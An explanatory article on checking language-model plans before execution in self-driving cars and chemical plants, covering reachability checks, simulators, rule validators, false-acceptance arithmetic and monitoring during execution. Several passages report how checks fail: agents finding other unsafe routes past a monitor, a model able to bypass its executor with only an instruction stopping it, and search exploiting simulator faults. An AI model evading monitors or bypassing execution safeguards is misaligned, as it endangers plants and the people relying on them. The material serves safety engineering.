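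*SanDRA* shows how this works with a language model. OpenAI's GPT-4o ranked three actions, such as slowing down and staying in the lane, from a written description of the traffic. Reachability analysis checked them in order, and the car took the first that passed, or a fallback if none did. In one scene, the model was told to drive faster, and its first two suggestions would have led to collisions. The third avoided them but broke the rule on safe distances, so the car stopped. With traffic rules left out of the check, at least one of the three suggestions passed in 99.8% of 800 recorded city scenes.

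Because this check is a calculation and not a statistical test, checking a second plan does not add another chance of passing by luck. But the planner and checker use the same picture of the surroundings, so if the sensors have missed a pedestrian, the check may approve every suggested plan. For this reason, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the idea of a verified backup to perception. It notes that duplicate systems can share design faults and that using different algorithms or sensors makes this less likely.

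### What recorded drives can show about a planner

A checker can keep a poor planner from causing crashes, but the ride may be slow and full of sudden braking. Developers also want to know how well a planner drives. They can start with shadow mode, which takes few resources and compares the path the planner proposes with what the car did on live or recorded drives.

This comparison is open-loop, so, as with the battery controller, it cannot show how errors build up. Suppose a planner drifts 10 cm to the left every second. In shadow mode, the human driver keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so each one-second proposal starts from there and looks almost perfect. The BMW in the Munich tests is 2.17 metres wide, which leaves 67 cm on each side in a 3.5-metre lane. If the planner were driving, the drift would add up and the car would cross the line in less than seven seconds.

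Recordings also cannot show how other road users would have reacted to the planner's choices, such as whether a van's driver would have braked if the car had pulled out in front. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that open-loop scores often penalise a planner for choosing a different but equally good path, for example overtaking where the human driver waited.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published results for eight driving systems on an open-loop test, NAVSIM, and a closed-loop test, Bench2Drive. The rank correlation between the overall scores, which is 1 if both tests put the systems in the same order, was 0.90. Earlier work had found no reliable correlation between closed-loop performance and an older measure, the average distance between the proposed path and the human driver's.

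The results for the separate parts of the NAVSIM score are less encouraging. The score for progress along the route had a correlation of 0.83 with closed-loop driving, but the collision score had only 0.45. With eight systems, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so the collision score may have had no predictive value. Very cautious systems ranked high in the open-loop test but lost points in the closed-loop test for driving too slowly or running out of time.

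*DriveHierarchy* (2026) found weaker links between test scores and driving performance for models that process both images and text. It tested the models on recorded scenes at three levels of difficulty and then had them drive. The rank correlation with closed-loop driving was 0.664 for recognising what is in a scene, 0.596 for combining that information, and 0.418 for higher-level reasoning. The tests closest to planning therefore predicted driving least well, perhaps because the models still made most of their mistakes in perception.

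Some tests fall between the two types. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the planner controls a simulated car among road users who repeat their recorded movements. This would expose the drifting planner, because its errors now add up. But the other road users do not react, so if the simulated car brakes earlier than the recorded one did, the vehicle behind may hit it. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* recommends combining at least one test on recorded data with one in which other road users respond.

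A checker like TUM's removes part of the open-loop problem. Because it covers every lawful reaction, developers can tell from a recorded moment whether a plan would have been acceptable, whatever the van's driver might have done. They could run a new planner in shadow mode for weeks, count how many of its plans the checker rejects, and compare the result with the human driver's 1.64%. But to learn about situations that the planner would get into only by its own driving, they have to let it drive, first in simulation and then on a few real cars with the checker ready to intervene.

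## Recovery plans by language models in industrial plants: checking automatically before acting

A chemical plant usually changes more slowly than traffic, so when a pump fails, operators may have several minutes before the plant's protection system shuts it down. That is long enough for a computer to simulate a recovery plan before anyone carries it out. Controllers keep temperatures and levels at their targets, and the protection system stops the plant if a measurement crosses a limit. Operators normally handle anything in between, such as starting a spare pump or lowering production. Researchers at Imperial College London and Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg are testing whether language models can make these decisions if software checks each plan first. Their 2026 tests used simulated plants.

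### Propose, simulate, check and try again

Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, describe a loop with six steps:

1. Monitoring software, which is not a language model, detects and identifies a fault.
2. A language model chooses the operating state the plant should move to, using a database of the plant's equipment, states and limits.
3. A second call to the model turns that choice into commands, such as opening a valve or lowering a temperature target.
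4. A simulator copies the plant's current state, including the fault, and runs the commands forward.
5. A checker with fixed rules examines the commands and the simulated result. It looks for broken limits, slow recovery and violated interlocks (automatic locks that block dangerous commands).
6. If the plan passes, the plant carries it out. If it fails, the reasons go into the model's next prompt. When the attempts or the time run out, the plant's safety system takes over as the fallback.

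The team tried this on two plants with two small, cheap language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini. The first plant has four tanks, a main pump and a bypass pump, and the model only switches equipment on or off. The second is a reactor with a cooling jacket, where the model sets targets for temperature, liquid level and inflow.

| Plant and fault | GPT-4.1-mini, successes in 10 runs | GPT-4o-mini, successes in 10 runs |
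|---|---|---|
| Tanks: main pump failed | 10 | 10 |
| Tanks: main pump degraded | 10 | 5 |
| Tanks: clogged pipe | 10 | 10 |
| Tanks: faulty sensor | 10 | 6 |
| Tanks: leak | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor: cooling surface fouled | 8 | 9 |
| Reactor: outlet pump degraded | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor: cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 | 4 |

GPT-4.1-mini succeeded on its first attempt in all 50 tank trials, which puts its failure rate there below about 6%, but only for these five faults. Average times ranged from about 31 to 54 seconds, depending on the fault and the model. Each language model call took only two to four seconds of that.

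*Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models* (2024) reports an earlier experiment in which feedback after a rejection raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on a control task from 60% to 85%. With the stuck cooling valve, GPT-4.1-mini typically needed about two corrections but always succeeded. GPT-4o-mini never recovered after a rejected proposal, though it was allowed up to five corrections. With the degraded pump, its first call often chose a correct route around the pump, but its second call then switched the pump on. Retrying seems to fix slips much better than misunderstandings of the fault.

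Vyas and colleagues counted every run that ended in the fallback as a failure, even if the plant stayed safe. The success rates therefore measure how useful the planner is, not the share of bad plans the checker lets through (its false acceptance rate).

### Preconditions at each step and the goal at the end

Part of the checking needs no physics. *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) presents a program of the same name, built to check thousands of plans in an international competition. The program works only with facts that are true or false and with numbers that change over time. Its input is written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which describes each action by its preconditions (the facts that must hold before it) and its effects (the facts it changes).

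Suppose a coolant pump has failed. The spare pump is off, its inlet valve is closed, and the failed pump's line is still open. The goal is to have the spare running and the failed pump isolated.

| Step | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the spare pump's inlet valve | The valve is closed | The valve is open |
| 2. Start the spare pump | The inlet valve is open | The spare is running |
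| 3. Close the failed pump's line | The spare is running | The failed pump is isolated |

VAL starts from the initial facts, tests the first step's precondition, applies its effect and repeats this for each later step. A plan is executable if every precondition holds when its step is reached, and valid if the goal also holds at the end. Without step 3, the plan would still be executable but not valid. If someone swapped steps 2 and 3, VAL would reject the plan because the spare would not yet be running when the line closed. It would also suggest a repair.

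Some conditions must hold throughout an action. Suppose that while the pumps change over, the coolant temperature after t minutes is 60 + 12t − 3t² degrees, and the limit is 70. The temperature is 60 degrees at the start and at the end, four minutes later, so checking only then would miss the peak of 72 degrees in between. VAL solves the equation to find when the temperature crosses the limit, after about 1.2 and 2.8 minutes, and rejects the plan.

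Whether a plan counts as valid depends on the description of the plant. If an electrician has removed the spare pump's motor and nobody has updated the database, the three-step plan will still count as valid but will fail at step 2. *SCOPE* (Zhan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of missing facts in simulated household tasks. A method that used a classical planner succeeded in 90% of tasks in simple, unchanging homes, but in only 56% when new objects and conditions kept appearing. The paper's own method stayed at about 88% because it added facts to its description after failed attempts, for example that an object cannot be picked up. Failed attempts do little harm in a simulated kitchen, but in a plant each missing fact could lead to a failed recovery.

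The rules may also be wrong, especially if a language model writes them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites a benchmark in which only 25% to 34% of language models' translations into the planning language PDDL had the right meaning. A checker that uses a mistranslated rule will repeat the mistake every time it applies the rule, so people need to review the rules, as spacecraft engineers did for Remote Agent's checker.

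### What rules and simulations each catch

*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) compares symbolic checks like VAL's with simulation. Symbolic checks take very little computation, so the planner can try many times. Simulation is slower, but it can show, for example, that the plant cannot reach a permitted temperature target because the cooling valve is already fully open.

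| Check | Bad plans it can catch | Bad plans it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Format and range | Invented equipment, targets outside the permitted range | Permitted commands that make the fault worse |
| Preconditions and interlocks | Impossible routes, steps in the wrong order | Targets the equipment cannot reach |
| Evidence and procedure | Emergency measures without supporting measurements, skipped procedure steps | Properly justified commands with bad physical effects |
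| Simulation | Overheating, emptied vessels, slow recovery | Effects of unmodelled faults, harm after the simulated period |

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) compares several checks on a larger simulated plant that makes acetone and separates it in a distillation column. Of the 20 scenarios, each with one to three faults, 18 ended in a plant stop when there was no intervention. The language model could change targets, start spare pumps and request a few emergency measures, but it could not override the plant's 11 independent protective functions.

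| Check before acting | Stops, GPT-5 nano deciding repeatedly | Stops, GPT-5 nano deciding only after new events | Stops, Llama 3.2 3B deciding only after new events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and range only | 9 | 7 | 13 |
| Same plus a second opinion from the same language model | 11 | 6 | 15 |
| Same plus rules on evidence and procedure | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Same plus those rules and a simulation | 6 | 7 | 9 |
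| Same plus a simulation | 5 | 7 | 12 |

Two other models, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, had seven or eight stops whichever check they used. Each combination of model and check ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops may be due to chance. The larger differences suggest that checking helps most when the planner is weak or acts often. A second opinion from the same model was the least reliable check, perhaps because the model makes the same errors when checking as when planning.

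One leak shows why a check on format and range is not enough. A drum below the column's condenser was losing liquid, and GPT-5 nano lowered the target for the drum's level. The command was within the permitted range, but it made the controller draw off more liquid. The plant stopped 13 minutes after the leak began, whereas it would have run for 36 minutes if nobody had done anything. With simulation, the system instead reduced production and the flow of liquid back to the column, which kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended.

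The rules did surprisingly well for a check without any physics. They may have helped the small Llama model because it had to fill in a form with the evidence and procedure steps behind each command. In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, the model took no action without the rules but started the spare pump within two and a half minutes with them. The experiment can't separate the effect of the form from that of the rejections, since both changed together.

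In four scenarios the condenser had lost most of its cooling, and a separate analysis found that no single permitted action would keep the plant within its limits. A good checker should reject all of these actions, and the right response may be a controlled shutdown, even though counting plant stops makes a shutdown look like a failure.

These results leave out the effect of delay, because the simulated plant was paused while the computer worked. In the series of repeated decisions, GPT-5 nano took an average of 21 seconds per decision with only the basic check, 42 with the rules and 167 with simulation. Mistral, running on a local computer, averaged 405 seconds with simulation. One of the pump failures stops the plant after about 414 seconds, so an average Mistral decision with simulation would have left about nine seconds to act, even if the system had noticed the fault immediately.

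### How many bad plans get through

None of these studies measured a false acceptance rate, but simple arithmetic shows what one would mean. Let p be the share of the planner's proposals that are bad and f the false acceptance rate, and suppose the checker never rejects a good plan. Of all proposals, a share pf is bad and passes, and a share 1 − p is good and passes. If the planner retries until something passes, the share of bad plans among those accepted is

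pf/(pf + 1 − p).

| Bad proposals (p) | Bad plans among those accepted, f = 5% | Average attempts until one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 4.8% | 1.9 |
| 90% | 31% | 6.9 |

Even if a checker stops 95% of bad plans, almost a third of the plans it accepts can therefore be bad. For some models, p, the share of proposed plans that are bad, is realistically high. Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, asked DeepSeek V3 for routes through a small grid with two rooms. Without help, 84% of its routes broke a stated rule, for example by passing through a wall. They then used a simulator to find the first wrong step in each practice route and added the correct answer for that step to the prompt. On new problems, 11% of routes broke a rule. If the checker misses 5% of bad plans (f = 5%), that improvement would cut the share of accepted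 plans that are bad from 21% to 0.6%. Halving f instead would cut it only to 12%.

When faults differ in difficulty, retries further raise the share of bad plans among those that pass. Suppose half of all faults are easy, with p = 10%, and half are hard, with p = 90%. Among plans that pass on the first attempt, 4.8% are bad. Among plans that pass only on the fourth, about 31% are bad, because a fault that has already had three plans rejected is almost certainly hard. An operator should trust a plan less if the checker has already rejected several others for the same fault.

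Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming tasks where models retried until their code passed a set of tests. Among the programs that passed, those from weaker models were wrong more often, and some models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, no matter how many times they tried. When wrong programs carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and it could be zero if the penalty for a wrong program was greater than the benefit of a correct one.

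Limiting the number of attempts reduces how many bad plans reach the plant, but not their share among accepted plans. With p = 90%, f = 5% and at most four attempts, about 14% of faults end with a bad plan, 32% with a good one and 53% with the fallback. Without a limit, 31% end with a bad plan and 69% with a good one. Whether a limit of four is better depends on how much worse a bad plan is than the fallback.

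Running a check twice helps only if its errors vary between runs. If two checks each have f = 5% and err independently, together they let through 0.25% of bad plans, and the 31% falls to about 2%. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) adds that requiring repeated acceptance improves accuracy only if the checker accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones.

Engineers can estimate f by submitting plans they know to be bad, much as Remote Agent's testers inserted errors into good plans. In one such trial by Vyas and Mercangöz, the evidence and procedure rules blocked a test program's inadmissible proposals in 12 of 20 cases. They warn that this result is not a statistical estimate. It also depends heavily on which bad plans the testers think of. Ideally, the test plans would include mistakes the planner makes in practice.

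### Searching for the plan with the best score

A simulator can also choose between plans. In *OperAItor*, if no proposal fully restored the plant, the simulation check picked the one with the best simulated outcome, provided it was better than doing nothing. This rule mattered because the check accepted GPT-5 nano's first proposal in only 3% of the repeated decisions.

Choosing the plan with the best score introduces a bias known as the optimizer's curse. A plan's score combines its real quality with the simulator's error for that plan, so the chosen plan tends to be one whose error made it look better than it is. Suppose every candidate would really keep a reactor 5 degrees below its limit, and the simulator's errors are independent from plan to plan and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 2 degrees.

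| Candidates | Average margin the best-scoring plan appears to have | Same, with the average of two independent simulators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 degrees | 5.0 degrees |
| 4 | 7.1 degrees | 6.5 degrees |
| 100 | 10.0 degrees | 8.5 degrees |
| 10,000 | 12.7 degrees | 10.4 degrees |

The real margin is 5 degrees throughout, so a longer search only makes the plan look better. In practice, plans have different real margins, and searching finds better ones. If the real margins vary as much as the simulator's errors do, on average half of the winner's apparent lead over a typical plan is real. Choosing the winner is still sensible, but engineers should plan for a smaller margin than the simulator shows.

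Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose a fault in the simulator gives one plan in 1,000 an excellent score even though the plan would ruin the batch. If a language model proposes four plans, there is about a 0.4% chance that one of them benefits from the fault. If a search program tries 10,000, it will almost certainly find such a plan and rank it at or near the top. A simulator good enough to check a few proposals may therefore be unsafe to optimise against.

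If a second simulator's rare faults are independent of the first's, only about one plan in a million gets an undeservedly good score from both, and a search through 10,000 plans has about a 1% chance of including one. Engineers can also choose a plan with the first simulator and estimate that plan's margin with the second. Because the second simulator's errors did not affect the choice, its estimate has no selection bias. A second simulator offers little protection against errors it shares with the first, such as those caused by using the same wrong pump data.

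Engineers can also add noise by varying uncertain quantities between simulations. Suppose plan A stays 9 degrees below the temperature limit under expected conditions but loses 1 degree of that margin for each percent of cooling capacity that is missing. Plan B starts with a margin of 5 degrees and loses only 0.2 degrees per percent. A search under expected conditions picks A. But if cooling is 10% weaker than expected, A exceeds the limit by 1 degree, while B stays 3 degrees below it. A search that scores each plan by its worst result over that range therefore picks B. Adding noise cannot expose problems caused by a process the simulator leaves out, such as an unknown side reaction.

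*OperAItor* could not show the curse because its simulator was an exact copy of the simulated plant, so there were no simulator errors to select. Vyas and Mercangöz plan to test imperfect simulators next.

### Checking the whole plan or each step

Checking a whole plan before it starts can reveal that an early step makes a later one impossible, for example by closing a valve that step 30 needs open. But conditions in the plant can change after the check, so the plan may be out of date by the time it reaches step 30.

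Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, compared three approaches for language models that complete tasks by calling software tools. In the first, the model chose each call after seeing the result of the last. In the second, it wrote a plan and then followed it. In the third, a language model checked the plan for missing tools, unmet preconditions and wrong references before the plan was followed. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4 on two benchmarks: BFCL, which tests sequences of function calls, and ToolSandbox, in which calls change stored data.

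| Approach | BFCL: task completed | BFCL: no invalid call | ToolSandbox: task completed | ToolSandbox: no invalid call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 61% | 69% | 59% | 74% |
| Unchecked plan | 94% | 47% | 69% | 48% |
| Checked plan | 94% | 94% | 63% | 94% |

When plans were not checked, the model often made an invalid call, received an error message and then recovered. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick completed 148 of 200 BFCL tasks without plan checks, 138 of them after an invalid call. Software can reject an invalid call and leave its data unchanged, whereas a plant may carry out a wrong command if it is physically possible. For recovery plans, the share of runs without an invalid step is therefore more relevant than the share of tasks completed.

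The advantage disappeared on a third benchmark, which covers airline and retail customer service. The researchers suggest that customers' replies and changes in the data may have made the plans out of date. In a separate test on this benchmark, using GPT-5.4 as the checker changed the share of runs without an invalid call by only 0.6 percentage points (confidence interval −1.8 to 3.0) and added about three minutes.

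When a checker reviews only one step at a time, small error rates add up over a plan. Suppose 10% of proposed steps are bad and the checker wrongly accepts 5% of those. About 0.55% of accepted steps are then bad. Over forty steps, the chance of at least one bad step is about 20% if the errors are independent. Blocking bad steps also doesn't ensure that the plan works. A review by Dantas and colleagues cites a study in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for most of their main claims as very weak, and this claim rests on a single study.

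For a recovery that lasts hours, operators can combine the two approaches. Software checks the whole plan first, then rechecks the remaining steps before each one, starting from the plant's measured state. If one simulation takes 20 seconds, forty of them add about 13 minutes, which would be too slow for a pump failure that stops the plant in seven. In that case, the software could simulate the plan once and repeat only the symbolic checks, which take almost no time.

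### Stopping when measurements depart from the prediction

When a plan is simulated before execution, the executor can check the simulation's predictions as it carries out the plan. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, used this approach for unfamiliar puzzle games. A language model wrote a small program that predicted how the game would respond, planned with it, and sent the plan to an executor. After each move, the executor compared the predicted screen with the real one and stopped at the first difference. The model then had to correct its program before planning again. With GPT-5.5, the system completely solved 15 of 25 games. Rodionov did not test the system without the comparison, so how much the comparison helped is unknown.

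The model could also bypass the executor and play moves directly, and the only safeguard was an instruction not to. In a plant, the planner should not have this access.

Plant measurements are noisy, so an exact match is too strict a test. Suppose the executor makes 200 comparisons during a plan and stops when a reading is more than three standard deviations from the forecast. If the noise is normal and independent, there is about a 42% chance of at least one false stop even when the forecast is correct. Requiring three such readings in a row nearly eliminates false stops but slows the response. *OperAItor* uses this rule to detect faults, with readings every half minute, so confirmation takes at least a minute after the first abnormal reading.

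The forecast also helps the monitor tell a recovery from a new fault. Lowering a reactor's inflow may make its temperature and level swing for several minutes. A monitor that checks only for normal values would raise a false alarm, and one that ignores all changes during a recovery could miss a second fault. Comparing the actual swing with the simulated one avoids both problems, as long as the simulator predicts the swing's size and timing roughly correctly.

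A confirmed mismatch also undermines the approval of the remaining steps, because that approval relied on the same simulator. Simulating those steps again from the new measurements corrects the starting point but does not fix the cause of the mismatch. For example, if the spare pump delivers only 70% of the predicted flow, the software can enter the measured flow into the simulator and ask for a new plan. If nobody can explain the difference in time, the fallback is the better choice, because a new plan would depend on a simulator that has just been wrong for unknown reasons.
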